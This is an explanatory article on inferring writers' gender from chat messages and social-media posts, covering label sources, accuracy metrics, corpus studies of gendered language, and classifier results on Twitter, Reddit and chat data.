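# Inferring Gender from Chat Text, and What Language Models Infer About Their Users

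## What is being inferred, and how accuracy is measured

Attribute inference means guessing a personal fact about a writer, such as gender or age, that the writer did not state. Computer scientists have tried to infer gender for more than two decades, mostly under the older name of author profiling. According to Larson (2017), in *Gender as a Variable in Natural-Language Processing*, an early and widely cited example is a 2002 study in which Koppel and colleagues used machine learning to predict the gender of authors in the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts. Later researchers moved on to blogs, tweets and chat messages, which are shorter and less formal. Since 2023 they have also tested general-purpose language models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Advertisers can use these guesses, but many writers would rather nobody made them, and a wrong guess misgenders the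 writer.

Suppose a viewer of a live game broadcast types "omg you played that so well, my sister would love this" and adds a heart. A reader learns only that the writer claims to have a sister, but many readers would guess from the heart and the "omg" that the writer is a woman. For *Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard*, Nguyen, Trieschnigg and colleagues (2014) built an online game in which players guessed the gender of Dutch Twitter users from their tweets alone. Of the 181 players who judged a 16-year-old boy who wrote short affectionate messages with hearts, 77% thought he was a girl.

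### Whose gender

The message raises three different questions: the gender of the person typing, the gender of the streamer (the person broadcasting on the channel) they are addressing, and whether the person typing tends to watch men or women. The words themselves reveal only the gender of the sister, who is neither the person typing nor the streamer. Answering one question does not answer the others, but it is easy to mistake a result about one for a result about another. *Gendered Conversation in a Social Game-Streaming Platform* (Nakandala, Ciampaglia and colleagues, 2016), the best-known study of chat on the streaming site Twitch, predicted the streamer's gender and which gender of streamer a viewer posts to, but never the viewer's own gender.

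Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification*, similarly distinguished between the person speaking, the person spoken to and the person spoken about. "Hello!" reveals nobody's gender, while "Hey, John, I'm Jane!" reveals the gender of both the speaker and the person addressed. They tested whether a system trained to recognise gender in one of these roles could recognise it in the others. The test sentences were easy because crowd workers had rewritten each one to make somebody's gender very clear. A system trained only on the speaker's gender was right 78% of the time for speakers, 57% for the person addressed and 47% for the person spoken about, where chance is 50%. Each score is the average of the system's accuracy for men and for women.

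The three are hard to separate in ordinary text because people adjust how they write to their readers. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that the boy with the hearts talked mostly to female friends on Twitter, and they suggest that he had adapted his style to theirs. If so, the players mistook a sign of his audience's gender for a sign of his own.

### How a system makes the guess

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories, usually after learning from examples labelled with the right answer. For gender, a researcher collects texts by people whose gender they think they know and turns each text into numbers. The simplest method is a bag of words, which counts how often each word occurs and ignores the order. The program then finds a weight for each word, so that some words move the total towards "woman" and others towards "man", and applies those weights to new writers. Because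 it learns only from the examples, it needs many of them. Flekova, Carpenter and colleagues (2016), in *Analyzing Biases in Human Perception of User Age and Gender from Text*, trained a classifier of this sort on 11,196 Twitter users.

A language model needs none of this preparation. Someone pastes in the text and asks for the writer's gender, and the model answers from associations it learned while being trained to predict text. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) point out in *Beyond Memorization* that this removes the expensive steps of gathering a training set and training a model on it. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, classify the practice as a type of privacy incident called "indirect attribute inference", separate from cases where a model leaks text it has stored.

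### Where the right answers come from

Researchers score a guess by comparing it with an answer, called a label, which can come from several sources. *Much Ado About Gender* (Pinney, Raj and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 598 papers on search and recommendation systems and found 73 that used gender as a variable. In 53 of these, the labels came from people's own statements, or the data came from a public source where it seemed fair to assume this. Human annotators supplied the labels in 16, and researchers inferred them from information such as names, voices or pictures in 7. Seven papers set out to predict gender, and only two of them relied on self-identification.

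Self-reported gender is the best label for most purposes, because people know their own gender better than anyone else does. The label can still be wrong, most obviously when a form offers only "male" and "female" and the person is neither. People can also decline to answer, and they may write differently from those who answer.

A profile's gender field is an indirect form of self-report, because the user filled it in for the website and not for a study. Larson criticizes several well-known papers that used such fields for not reporting how many users had stated a gender, what options the site gave them, or how the researchers handled people posing as someone else. Tumblr does not ask for gender at sign-up, so *Large-scale Gender/Age Prediction of Tumblr Users* (2020) took its labels from Yahoo's internal data. The researchers decided against using first names because a name like Avery could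 belong to someone of any gender.

Names pose worse problems for inferring gender than ambiguous cases like Avery. Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) note in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* that Andrea and Nicola are usually boys' names in Italy and girls' names in Germany. Many Chinese names lose any association with gender when written in the Roman alphabet, and rare names reveal little about gender anywhere. If a researcher assigns the more likely gender to everyone with an uninformative name, for example by counting every Miaoran as a woman because a tool rates the name 60% female, the errors become systematic. If the researcher drops those people instead, the sample no longer resembles the population. Gautam and colleagues add that nobody can know how large the error is without asking the people concerned. An error rate measured on American social scientists is therefore little help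 in estimating the error for users in India.

Labelling gender from photographs and video introduces a different distortion, because it works only for people who show themselves. *Gender Inference using Statistical Name Characteristics in Twitter* (2016) started with 50,000 Twitter users. Three crowd workers looked at each profile picture, and only the 12,681 users on whom all three agreed got a label. For *Arap-Tweet* (2018), a collection of Arabic tweets, annotators replaced any user whose gender they could not tell for lack of a photo or other clue. Nakandala and colleagues labelled streamers by watching their webcam video and left out those who did not use a webcam. All these labels record how a person looks to a stranger. That often matches how the person identifies, but the method cannot detect when it does not.

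The remaining source is a reader's judgement of the text itself. Flekova and colleagues tested how reliable these judgements are, using Twitter users whose gender was known from other public profiles. Nine people read 20 tweets by each user and voted. The majority was right 85.8% of the time, in a sample where always guessing "woman" would have been right 51.9% of the time. Readers mistook men for women more often than the reverse. The researchers then trained one classifier on the readers' votes and another on the users' stated gender. Training on the votes reproduced the readers' tendency to mistake men for women and made it stronger. The classifier trained this way recognised 79% of the men, where the other recognised 86%, and was less accurate overall (83.4% against 85.3%).

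Accuracy measured against readers' guesses can also be circular. If readers decide that a writer is a woman because she uses hearts, and a system does the same, the system scores well because it shares their stereotype, whether or not the label is right. Staab and colleagues labelled Reddit users by reading their comments, and recorded how certain they were of each label. They could also see which forums the comments came from, information they withheld from the models they tested. These precautions help, but the labels are still educated guesses.

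### Why there are usually two categories

Nearly all of this work sorts people into men and women. Of the 73 papers in Pinney and colleagues' review, 62 treated gender as binary without comment. Any third category was something like "unisex" or "other", and none affirmed a nonbinary identity. Dinan and colleagues included a "neutral" label, but it covers both nonbinary characters and things with no gender by definition, such as a magic tree.

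Part of the reason is practical, since researchers mostly inherit their labels from websites and registers that offered only two options. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025), a study of co-authorship in computer science, used four tools that guess gender from names. All four return only "man" or "woman", so they could not label a nonbinary academic correctly. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which every tool misclassified all 139 nonbinary respondents. Small groups are also hard to analyse, and one dataset that Pinney and colleagues recommend as a model began with more than 20 gender identities from Wikidata and merged them into "male", "female", a third category and "unknown".

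A deeper objection is that researchers cannot discover more than two categories with a study that allows only two. Larson quotes Bamman and colleagues, who called such an analysis a "house of mirrors" because its results can only confirm its assumptions. Nguyen and colleagues instead placed each Twitter user on a scale according to the share of players who guessed "male". Men and women overlapped a good deal, rather than forming the two clusters expected if the categories fitted well, and the players split almost evenly over one 40-year-old woman. In the two-category tests behind the scores that follow, a nonbinary writer is either left out, in which case the score does not apply to them, or given a wrong label, in which case the system gets credit for misgendering them.

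### What the scores mean

Accuracy is the share of guesses that are right, and it is hard to interpret without knowing who is in the sample. If 80 of 100 writers are men, a system that ignores the text and always guesses "man" is 80% accurate. The score from always guessing the larger group is called the majority baseline, and a system that has learned something from the text should beat it.

Recall and precision are calculated separately for each group. Recall for women is the share of women whom the system identifies as women. Precision for women is the share of people the system identifies as women who are women. In the example, recall is 100% for men and 0% for women. Precision is 80% for men and undefined for women, because the system never identifies anyone as a woman.

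Balanced accuracy is the average of the two recalls, here 50%. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) calls it macro recall and describes it as the chance of a right answer when you first pick a gender at random and then a person of that gender. With two groups, blind guessing gives 50% whatever the gender split in the sample, which makes the figure easy to compare between studies.

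F1 combines precision and recall for one group into a single number between 0 and 1. It is their harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For men in the example, this gives 2 × 0.8 × 1 ÷ 1.8, or about 0.89. For women it is 0 by convention. There are two common ways to combine these into one score. Macro F1 is the plain average, (0.89 + 0) ÷ 2, or about 0.44. Weighted F1 counts each group in proportion to its size, 0.8 × 0.89 + 0.2 × 0, or about 0.71. A weighted F1 of 0.71 sounds respectable, but the system in this example makes no use of the text.

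The table compares this system with a hypothetical one that does read the text and correctly identifies 90% of the men and half of the women.

| Score | Always "man" | Recognises 90% of men, 50% of women |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Recall for women | 0% | 50% |
| Precision for women | none called women | 56% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 70% |
| Weighted F1 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Macro F1 | 0.44 | 0.71 |

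The two have nearly the same accuracy but very different balanced accuracy and macro F1, which are better guides to whether text reveals gender. Precision also needs care, because it changes with the mix of people even if the system does not. With 50 men and 50 women, the imaginary system would still recognise 90% of the men and 50% of the women, but its precision for women would rise from 56% to 83%.

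Some real systems behave like the one in the middle column. When Dinan and colleagues trained a classifier only on the gender of the person addressed and then tested it on the gender of the person spoken about, it was right for 99.7% of the men and 0.5% of the women. Gautam and colleagues describe a simpler case from name-based tools. If most people in a dataset are men, labelling every unknown name "male" gives the highest accuracy available, even though it is wrong for everyone who is not a man.

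Researchers use the name "macro F1" for two formulas. One averages the F1 scores of the groups, as above. The other averages precision and recall across the groups, then combines those two averages. Both give the same score to the system that always outputs "man". If that system changed one answer and correctly identified one of the 20 women, the first formula would give 0.49 and the second 0.66. Opitz and Burst (2019) found in *Macro F1 and Macro F1* that the second formula gives heavily biased classifiers scores that are too high, and they recommend the first.

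Weighted F1 does worst in Opitz's analysis. One of its problems is that adding a correctly labelled person to the test can lower the score. Researchers still use it, but a score has to be judged against the proportions of men and women in the sample. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) reports a weighted F1 of 0.76 for a language model asked to infer the gender of people who had donated their ChatGPT histories. In a sample that was 80% men, that would be barely better than always guessing "man". The paper's majority baseline, the score from always guessing the larger group, was 0.52, which means that group was about 66% of the sample. The model therefore inferred a good deal from the conversations, but it identified only half of the women.

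## Corpus studies of how women and men write online

Any system that guesses gender from text relies on women and men using words at different rates. Sociolinguists, who study how language varies between social groups, measure those rates by counting words in large collections of text, called corpora. Bamman, Eisenstein and Schnoebelen (2014), in *Gender Identity and Lexical Variation in Social Media*, counted the words in 9.2 million tweets that 14,464 people in the United States posted in the first half of 2011. They kept only users who exchanged public messages with 4 to 100 contacts, to screen out celebrities, companies and spam accounts. They assigned gender by first name, using US Social Security records. That method has the weaknesses described earlier, but few names in this sample were ambiguous. The median user had a name that belongs to one gender 99.6% of the time.

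### What differs on average

For each of the 10,000 most common words, the researchers compared the share of women who used it with the share of men. After correcting for the thousands of tests this required, they found more than 500 words that leaned female and more than 500 that leaned male. Women more often used pronouns, emotion words such as "love" and "sad", emoticons, abbreviations such as "lol" and "omg", and stretched spellings such as "coooool". Men more often used swear words, numbers and technology words. Among family words, "mom", "sister" and "husband" leaned female, while "wife" and "bro" leaned male.

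The researchers then sorted the words into eight classes and measured each class's share of women's and men's text. Women used emoticons and unpronounceable abbreviations about 40% more often than men, at 43 per 1,000 words against 30. Men named people, teams, companies and products about 30% more often, at 25 per 1,000 words against 19. The other gaps were small in absolute terms; dictionary words, for example, made up 74.2% of women's text and 74.9% of men's.

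*How desirable is alignment between LLMs and linguistically diverse human users?* (2025) reviews earlier research in which men used more numbers, articles, long words and swear words than women. In the Twitter data, men also used more numbers and swear words, but there was no gender difference in articles. The paper also covers a study of whether women talk more than men, in which the 210 women spoke an average of 16,215 words a day and the 186 men 15,669, a gap of about 3%.

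### Users who contradict the averages

Bamman and colleagues tested whether these gaps arise because gender shapes style directly, with women as a group writing expressively and men as a group writing about facts and things. They took equal numbers of women and men and had an algorithm sort them into 20 clusters by the words they used, without using their gender. Seventeen clusters had at least 100 members, and in 14 of these at least 60% of the members were of one gender. Word use therefore tracks gender, but the clusters differ so much that several reverse the overall pattern.

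The table shows three of them beside the averages. Each figure is a percentage of all words and symbols.

| Word class | All women | All men | "hubs", "recipe", "giveaway" (90% women) | "finna", "wyd", "lmaoo" (26% women) | "api", "developer", "ios" (15% women) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary words | 74.2 | 74.9 | 75.6 | 69.0 | 77.7 |
| Emoticons and unpronounceable abbreviations | 4.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
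| Other non-standard words | 3.6 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 11.2 | 1.3 |
| Named people, teams, products | 1.9 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Swear words and taboo terms | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 2.32 | 0.34 |

The first cluster has the highest share of women, and its members use more dictionary words and fewer non-standard ones than the average man. They may be older, since one of their typical words is "hubs", short for "husband". The second is mostly male, but its members use more emoticons and abbreviations than the average woman. Many of its typical words are features of African-American English. The third consists mainly of men who seem to tweet about their work in technology, and they swear less than the average woman. Word counts reflect age, ethnicity and occupation, and comparing all women with all men mixes these together.

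The mostly female clusters included 1,242 men and the mostly male ones included 1,052 women, together about 18% of everyone in the 17 clusters. Bamman and colleagues object to treating these people as noise. They point to an earlier study of an American high school, where boys generally spoke less standard English than girls, but one group of rebellious girls spoke the least standard English of all.

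### Topic and genre

Men name things more often than women on average, and Bamman and colleagues conclude that this is because men more often tweet about hobbies and careers that involve many names. Anyone who tweets about basketball, for example, has to name players. Women in the sports, politics and technology clusters named things about as often as the men there, and well above the rate for men overall. This counts against reading the average as a sign that men prefer to convey information.

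Herring and Paolillo (2006), in *Gender and genre variation in weblogs*, had already found something similar in blogs. They were checking the Gender Genie, a popular website that guessed a writer's gender from common words such as "she" and "the". The site drew on work by Argamon, Koppel and colleagues. Their paper, *Gender, Genre, and Writing Style in Formal Written Texts*, compared men's and women's writing in the British National Corpus and found that women used more personal pronouns, while men used more articles and other words that specify nouns. But women also write more diary-style blogs, which use "I" and "we" more than news commentary does, and men write most of the "filter" blogs, which link to and comment on outside events.

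To separate the effects of gender and genre, Herring and Paolillo collected 127 entries from 44 blogs, split almost evenly between women and men and between diary and filter entries. Author gender had no significant overall effect on either the "female" or the "male" set of words. Genre did predict the "female" set. For "I" and its variants, the regression estimate was −0.48 for filter entries and −0.015 for female authors, where zero means no difference. Genre's overall effect on the "male" set just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). Five of the 12 kinds of word did differ by gender, but two of these differences were the opposite of what was predicted, with men using "you" more and women using more quantifiers, such as "some" and "many".

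Herring and Paolillo ran 66 blog entries from their sample through the Gender Genie, which identified the author's gender correctly 45.5% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Its "male" and "female" labels matched the type of entry more often, 61% of the time. For example, a man's diary entry about lost sleep and blog housekeeping contained 9% "female" words and 6% "male" ones, while a woman's entry about the Iraq war contained 3% "female" words and 10% "male" ones.

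A hypothetical example shows how genre can produce an apparent gender difference. Suppose "I" makes up 8% of the words in diary entries and 3% of the words in filter entries, whether a woman or a man writes them. If 70% of women's entries are diaries and 30% of men's are, "I" will average 6.5% of women's words and 4.5% of men's. A classifier could use this gap to guess gender, even though women and men use "I" at the same rate within each genre. But it would have learned to recognise diaries, so it would fail on a site where everyone writes them.

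Gender still matters in this example because it affects who writes diaries. Herring and Paolillo make the same point about real blogs, and add that men's and women's blogs will often differ in practice for that reason. Their sample was also small enough that they could easily have missed gaps as narrow as most of those on Twitter, so the study is better evidence that genre matters a great deal than that gender has no direct effect.

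### The person on the other end

Writers also adjust to their readers, as the Dutch boy with the hearts seems to have done. Bamman and colleagues looked for signs of this in the people each user exchanged messages with, and found that 63% of these connections were between people of the same gender. They then trained a classifier on word counts and used its confidence to measure how typical each person's language was for their gender. On average, a woman's contacts were 58% female. The figure was 77% for the tenth of women whose language the classifier rated most female, and 40% for the tenth it rated least female. A man's contacts were 67% male on average, with 78% for the tenth of men whose language was most typical and 49% for the tenth whose language was least typical.

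The correlation between language and contacts was 0.38 for women and 0.33 for men. Squaring these figures shows that the two share about 14% of their variation for women and 11% for men. This is a clear link for social data, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

The link between people's language and their friends' gender may arise because people write like their friends, or because they choose friends who share their interests and so already write like them. Wrong gender labels could also account for part of the link. If a woman called Jordan were labeled a man because of her name, the analysis would count her as a man with unusually feminine language and unusually many female friends.

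An experiment can settle the direction by controlling who the writer talks to. In *Where is the gender in gendered language?*, Thomson, Murachver and Green (2001) asked people to exchange e-mails with two "netpals", both played by an experimenter. One netpal wrote in a style typical of women and the other in a style typical of men. The netpal's style predicted the language of the replies, but the participant's gender did not. A second experiment varied the netpal's stated gender and style separately, and style again had the greatest effect.

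*Predicting gender from electronic discourse* (Thomson and Murachver, 2001), published the same year by two of the same researchers, appears to show the opposite. People again wrote to a netpal, and a statistical combination of language features classified the writers by gender with 91.4% accuracy. Readers who saw 16 of the messages correctly identified the author's gender for 14. The two studies are compatible if people have a habitual style that differs somewhat by gender and shifts when a partner writes in a strongly gendered one. A message would then reflect both people's styles, and a reader who sees only one side of the exchange could not tell how much comes from each.

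Private chats show the same convergence outside the laboratory. For *Linguistic Accommodation in Teenagers' Social Media Writing*, Hilte, Vandekerckhove and Daelemans (2020) collected 433,731 WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger messages, more than 2.5 million words, from 1,384 Flemish teenagers. The teenagers donated existing conversations, so they had not been writing for researchers, and they stated their own gender. The team had previously found that girls used more emoji, capitals and repeated letters, while boys used more slang and dialect. In conversations that included both girls and boys, they wrote more alike, but the shift was uneven and statistically significant for only one group of features.

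Comparing all the girls' messages in this corpus with all the boys' could mislead, because the two groups differed in the company they wrote in as well as in gender. Mixed conversations supplied 49% of the boys' words but only 27% of the girls'.

In *Influence of Communication Partner's Gender on Language*, 40 people each had three-minute spoken conversations with a trained male partner and a trained female partner. The speaker's own gender made no significant difference to any of the ten features the researchers coded, which included hedges, pronouns and interruptions. People of both genders interrupted more and used more dependent clauses when talking to a woman.

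### Chatrooms and instant messages

Some early writers on the internet expected anonymity to make gender invisible online. *Gender and (A)nonymity in Computer-Mediated Communication* (Herring and Stoerger, 2013) examines this claim in a survey of research going back to 1989. An experiment by Lipinski-Harten and Tafarodi, reported in *A Comparison of Conversational Quality in Online and Face-to-Face First Encounters*, supports it. Students who had never met talked for 30 minutes, either in person or by online chat, and gender differences that appeared in person were absent online.

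Results from public chatrooms are more mixed. Kapidzic and Herring (2011), in *Gender, Communication, and Self-Presentation in Teen Chatrooms Revisited*, took 200 messages from each of five teenage chat sites. The messages averaged 5.5 words. Counts of word types showed no strong gender differences and varied from site to site, apparently with the topic. Boys used "I", "me" and "my" about a third more often than girls, the reverse of the usual pattern.

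Kapidzic and Herring coded each message by hand for tone and found that girls were more often friendly and boys were more often flirtatious or aggressive. These differences are statistically significant but modest, since the test statistics convert to correlations of about 0.17 for friendliness and 0.14 for flirting. The gender labels came largely from usernames such as "MizSweetGirl" and from what people said about themselves. The sample therefore consists mostly of teenagers who were advertising their gender, on sites where many were looking for a date, and they may well have written the way girls and boys were expected to.

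People can also use those expectations to deceive. In *Assessing Gender Authenticity in Computer-Mediated Language Use*, Herring and Martinson (2004) studied the Turing Game, an online text-chat game in which contestants all claimed to be the same gender and judges tried to spot the impostors. The judges were wrong about 53% of the 47 performances that the researchers could score. They seem to have relied on stereotyped content, such as answers about shopping or cars, which is easy to fake.

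Herring and Martinson argue that style is a better guide to gender than content because people cannot control it as easily. Their counts give this only weak support. "Male" features made up 38% of the gendered style features that men used and 37% of those that women used. Message length separated the two groups somewhat better, with real men averaging 14.8 words and real women 13.0.

Even length is an unreliable sign of gender, because men write more in some settings and women in others. In the teenage chatrooms, boys wrote slightly longer messages than girls (6.0 words against 4.8). In Herring and Paolillo's blogs, women wrote longer entries, at about 340 words against 220. *Exploring Gender Differences in Chronic Pain Discussions on Reddit* (2025) also found longer posts by women, averaging 72 words against 45 for men. Men's posts in that study were slightly easier to read, scoring 73.2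 against 72.3 on a scale that runs to about 100.

The gender difference in spelling and punctuation also reverses between settings. Women on Twitter used more non-standard forms than men, but among American college students sending instant messages, men used more. Baron's *Discourse Structures in Instant Messaging* examined where the students broke a thought into separate messages. Pairs of men broke up their thoughts much as people do in speech, while the conversations of pairs of women were closer to traditional writing. According to Science News Explores' *The snappy lingo of instant messages*, Baron also found that men tended to type short phrases and women complete sentences, in a set of 23 conversations.

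### From group averages to one writer

Even a consistent difference between women and men may be of little use for guessing one person's gender. Suppose the rates at which women and men use emoticons follow two bell curves whose averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. With 7,000 people in each group, the gap would be about 12 times its standard error, far too large to be chance. Yet however large the sample, the best possible guess about one person from that rate alone would be right only 54% of the time.

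The Twitter figures give a similar result for a single word. If you pick one emoticon or abbreviation at random from equal amounts of text by women and men, the chance that a woman wrote it is 4.28 ÷ (4.28 + 2.99), or 59%. For a swear word picked the same way, the chance that a man wrote it is also 59%.

Bamman and colleagues' classifier did far better than this, identifying gender correctly for 88% of users in a sample that was 56% men, because it combined evidence from 10,000 words and had about 640 tweets per person. Someone who types one emoticon usually types many, so ten from the same person are much weaker evidence of gender than ten independent clues. If they were independent, each would multiply the odds that the writer is a woman by about 1.4, and ten would bring the odds to roughly 36 to 1.

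Extra text also improves gender predictions less for people who are atypical of their gender. A woman who tweets about software all day uses the vocabulary of a cluster of users that is 85% men. More tweets of the same kind may only raise the probability that a word-counting system assigns to her being a man.

Chat often provides too little text for clues about gender to accumulate. Bamman and colleagues measured how accuracy changed with the number of words per user. With no text, knowing the gender mix of someone's contacts gave the right answer 63% of the time. Once the classifier had 1,000 words from each person, information about contacts no longer helped, but accuracy was still rising with more text. At 5.5 words a message, 1,000 words is about 180 chat messages, and more than half of the participants in Kapidzic and Herring's sample posted only one or two.

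## Classifiers trained on chat messages and posts

A trained classifier's accuracy at guessing gender depends above all on how much each person has written. *Inferring gender of Reddit users* (Vasilev, 2018) found that one classifier correctly guessed the gender of 63% of users with at most five comments and 93% of users with 101 to 500.

### From word counts to a guess

Naive Bayes, the simplest classifier of this kind, works with odds. The odds are the probability that the writer is a woman divided by the probability that the writer is a man, so a 50% chance means odds of 1 and a 75% chance means odds of 3. Bayes' theorem gives the rule for updating the odds in the light of the text:

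odds after reading = odds before reading × P(text | woman) ÷ P(text | man)

P(text | woman) is the probability that a woman would write exactly this text. Nobody can estimate that by counting, because most messages occur only once. The program therefore assumes that, among writers of the same gender, each word is independent of the others. The probability of a message is then the product of the probabilities of its words, which are easy to estimate from labelled examples. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

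log posterior odds = log prior odds + log LR(word 1) + log LR(word 2) + …

The prior odds are the odds, before reading the text, that the writer is a woman, and the posterior odds are the same odds after reading it. A word's likelihood ratio (LR) is the rate at which women use the word divided by the rate at which men do.

If women and men are equally common, the prior odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0. If a message then contains one word that women use 1.5 times as often as men, the posterior odds are 1.5, and the probability that a woman wrote the message is 1.5 ÷ 2.5, or 60%. With three such words, the odds are 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 3.375, and the probability is 77%. For a word that men use more often, the logarithm of the ratio is negative and lowers the total.

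Several words together rarely provide that much evidence in practice because, like repeated emoticons, they are not independent clues. People who type "love", for example, also tend to type hearts. *Discriminating Gender on Twitter* (Burger, Henderson and colleagues, 2011) counted short runs of characters as well as whole words. In its sample, which was 55% women, women made up 69% of the users who had typed "lov", 68% for "love", 67% for "ove" and 73% for "i lov". Anyone who types "i love" produces all four. Multiplying the four likelihood ratios as if they were independent gives a 93% chance that the writer is a woman, when the true figure is close to 73%.

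Other classifiers also add up word weights but fit all the weights together, so that words giving overlapping evidence split the weight between them. Given the same words from the same Twitter users, naive Bayes was right 67.0% of the time and Balanced Winnow, which adjusts its weights after mistakes, was right 74.0% of the time. Logistic regression fits a starting value along with the weights. In Vasilev's version the starting value was −0.498, equivalent to a 38% chance that the writer is a woman before any words are added. "Husband" and "eyeshadow" raised the total, while "wife" and "chinos" lowered it. Misspellings such as "mabye" and "probally", which men on Reddit used more, also lowered it.

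### A month of Turkish chat

In an early test on real chat, Kucukyilmaz, Cambazoglu and colleagues at Bilkent University in Turkey logged a month of private messages on a Turkish chat server without telling the users (*Chat Mining for Gender Prediction*, 2006). They took each user's gender from the subscription details. About 1,500 users sent some 250,000 messages, which were 6.2 words long on average.

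The researchers classified all of a user's messages together as one document, rather than single messages. They used up to 3,000 words from each user and picked equal numbers of men and women from those who had written the most, so guessing one gender for everyone would be right 50% of the time. With 100 men and 100 women, naive Bayes reached 81.5% accuracy from the words alone and 81.9% from style features such as message length, punctuation, smileys and repeated letters.

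The researchers got their best result, 84.2%, after dropping two kinds of style feature. They chose that combination by its score on the same 200 people, so the figure is probably a little high, and with so few people, chance could move it by about five points either way. The result also comes from the server's most talkative users, while the average user wrote only about 1,000 words in the month.

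When the researchers cut the sample to 800 words per person, accuracy based on words fell from 81.5% to 74.7%, but accuracy based on style stayed at about 82%. A habit such as adding smileys shows up in almost any stretch of text, whereas a word that suggests the writer's gender, such as "kocam" ("my husband"), may take thousands of words to appear.

Most of the strongest predictive words pointed to men, led by "abi" ("brother") and "olm" ("buddy"). Both are also used to address another man, so the classifier may have partly learned who men talk to. In Burger and colleagues' Twitter study, by contrast, only five of the 1,000 most informative features pointed to men.

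### A single post

A classifier that sees only one short message has much less evidence to combine. *Predicting Age and Gender in Online Social Networks* (Peersman, Daelemans and Van Vaerenbergh, 2011) studied this problem using 1.5 million Flemish Dutch posts from the Belgian social network Netlog. Posts averaged 12.2 tokens, counting words, emoticons and punctuation marks. The labels came from users' profiles, which the researchers could not check.

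They wanted to catch adults posing as teenagers, so they never tested gender on its own. They sorted posts into four groups: girls under 16, boys under 16, women of 25 or older and men of 25 or older. The classifier chose the right group for 66.3% of posts, compared with 25% for random guessing. Their breakdown of the errors implies that it got the gender right for about 73% of posts and the age group right for about 89%. Age was easier to guess because teenagers and adults on Netlog wrote very differently.

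The 73% may be slightly too high because the researchers divided posts at random between training and testing, so the test could include writers whose other posts were in the training data. This probably made little difference, since they drew 5,000 posts per group from thousands of writers. Peersman and colleagues also cite a similar result from Zhang and Zhang, who reached 72.1% on 15-token pieces of blog posts.

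### One message against many

Burger and colleagues tested how accurately a classifier could infer Twitter users' gender from one tweet and from all their tweets. They found about 184,000 users who linked to a blog with a gender on its profile page. To check those genders, they read the Twitter self-descriptions of 1,000 users. In all 136 cases where someone had both a blog gender and a clear clue such as "mother to 3 boys", the two agreed. Always guessing "woman" would have been right for 54.9% of users. The classifier was right for 67.8% using one randomly chosen tweet per user, and for 75.5% using all of a user's tweets, 22 on average.

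If every tweet were an independent clue, the gain would be much larger. A majority vote over 21 independent guesses, each 67.8% likely to be right, would be right 96% of the time. The actual gain is smaller partly because many users had far fewer than 22 tweets, and partly because a person's tweets repeat the same clues.

A username can be more useful for predicting gender than all of a user's messages. Burger and colleagues' classifier was right 77.1% of the time from usernames alone and 81.4% from usernames and tweets together, a combination they note is typical of chat rooms. Adding the user's full name and self-description raised accuracy to 92.0%. High scores in this field therefore often depend on more than the message text.

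Vasilev's Reddit study covers a much wider range of text. He labelled users by the gender they stated, either in a tag beside their username or in the title of a request for relationship advice, where people write "[22M]" or "(29 F)". This gave him 305,000 labelled users and 193 million comments. He tested on 6,925 users and left out the forums that had supplied the labels.

His best classifier, a neural network that reads text one character at a time, had an F1 score of 82.3% for women and an accuracy of 86.3%. Always guessing "man" would have been 62.6% accurate. Logistic regression had an accuracy of 84.9%, although Vasilev trained it on less than a sixth of the comments. The table shows the neural network's results by how much each user had written.

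| Comments by the user | Users | Always guessing the larger group | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 950 | 55% | 63% |
| 6–10 | 352 | 51% | 76% |
| 11–50 | 1,018 | 52% | 81% |
| 51–100 | 600 | 58% | 88% |
| 101–500 | 1,755 | 62% | 93% |
| 501–1,000 | 735 | 70% | 93% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 1,391 | 76% | 95% |
| More than 10,000 | 124 | 85% | 94% |

Most of the improvement comes in the first hundred comments. However, the rows describe different people, so they differ in more than text length. Heavy commenters are mostly men, and many accounts in the top row are probably "throwaway" accounts made to ask one embarrassing question.

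The F1 score for women falls from 91% for users with 101–500 comments to 81% for those with more than 10,000. Vasilev suggests that several people may share the busiest accounts. A simpler explanation is that only 15% of the users in the top group are women, so a few men mislabelled as women are enough to lower the precision.

On single comments, the best F1 score for women was 49%. Shuffling the labels at random gave 21%, which means women wrote about 21% of the test comments. A program that always answered "woman" would score 35%, so a single Reddit comment is weak evidence of its author's gender.

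To classify a user, Vasilev averaged the probabilities for all their comments. In his example, a user's five comments score 0.4, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.7, for an average of 0.64. Naive Bayes would multiply the odds instead, giving 0.97. Averaging is less confident, but a clue that one person repeats in every comment is less likely to distort the result.

By 2018, researchers had a common test in PAN, an annual series of text-analysis contests. *Overview of the 6th Author Profiling Task at PAN 2018* (Rangel Pardo, Rosso and colleagues, 2018) describes that year's contest, which asked teams to identify the gender of Twitter users from 100 tweets each and from images they had posted. The best text-only entry, a linear classifier based on counts of words and short runs of characters, was right for 82.21% of the English-speaking users, 82.0% of the Spanish-speaking users and 80.9% of the Arabic-speaking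 users. A small neural network that used only single words came within about two points of it in English. According to Vasilev, the previous year's winner had averaged 82.5% over four languages with similar methods. Results had levelled off at a little over 80% for 100 tweets. Researchers have since tried GPT-4 on data from these contests.

The next table puts the main results in order of how much text the classifier had.

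| Study | Text per person | Always guessing the larger group | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burger and colleagues, Twitter | One tweet | 55% | 68% |
| Peersman and colleagues, Netlog | One post of about 12 tokens | 50% | about 73% |
| Burger and colleagues, Twitter | All tweets, 22 on average | 55% | 76% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, Dutch Twitter | 20–40 tweets | 51% | 69% |
| Flekova and colleagues, English Twitter | 100 tweets | 52% | 83% |
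| PAN 2018, English Twitter | 100 tweets | 50% | 82% |
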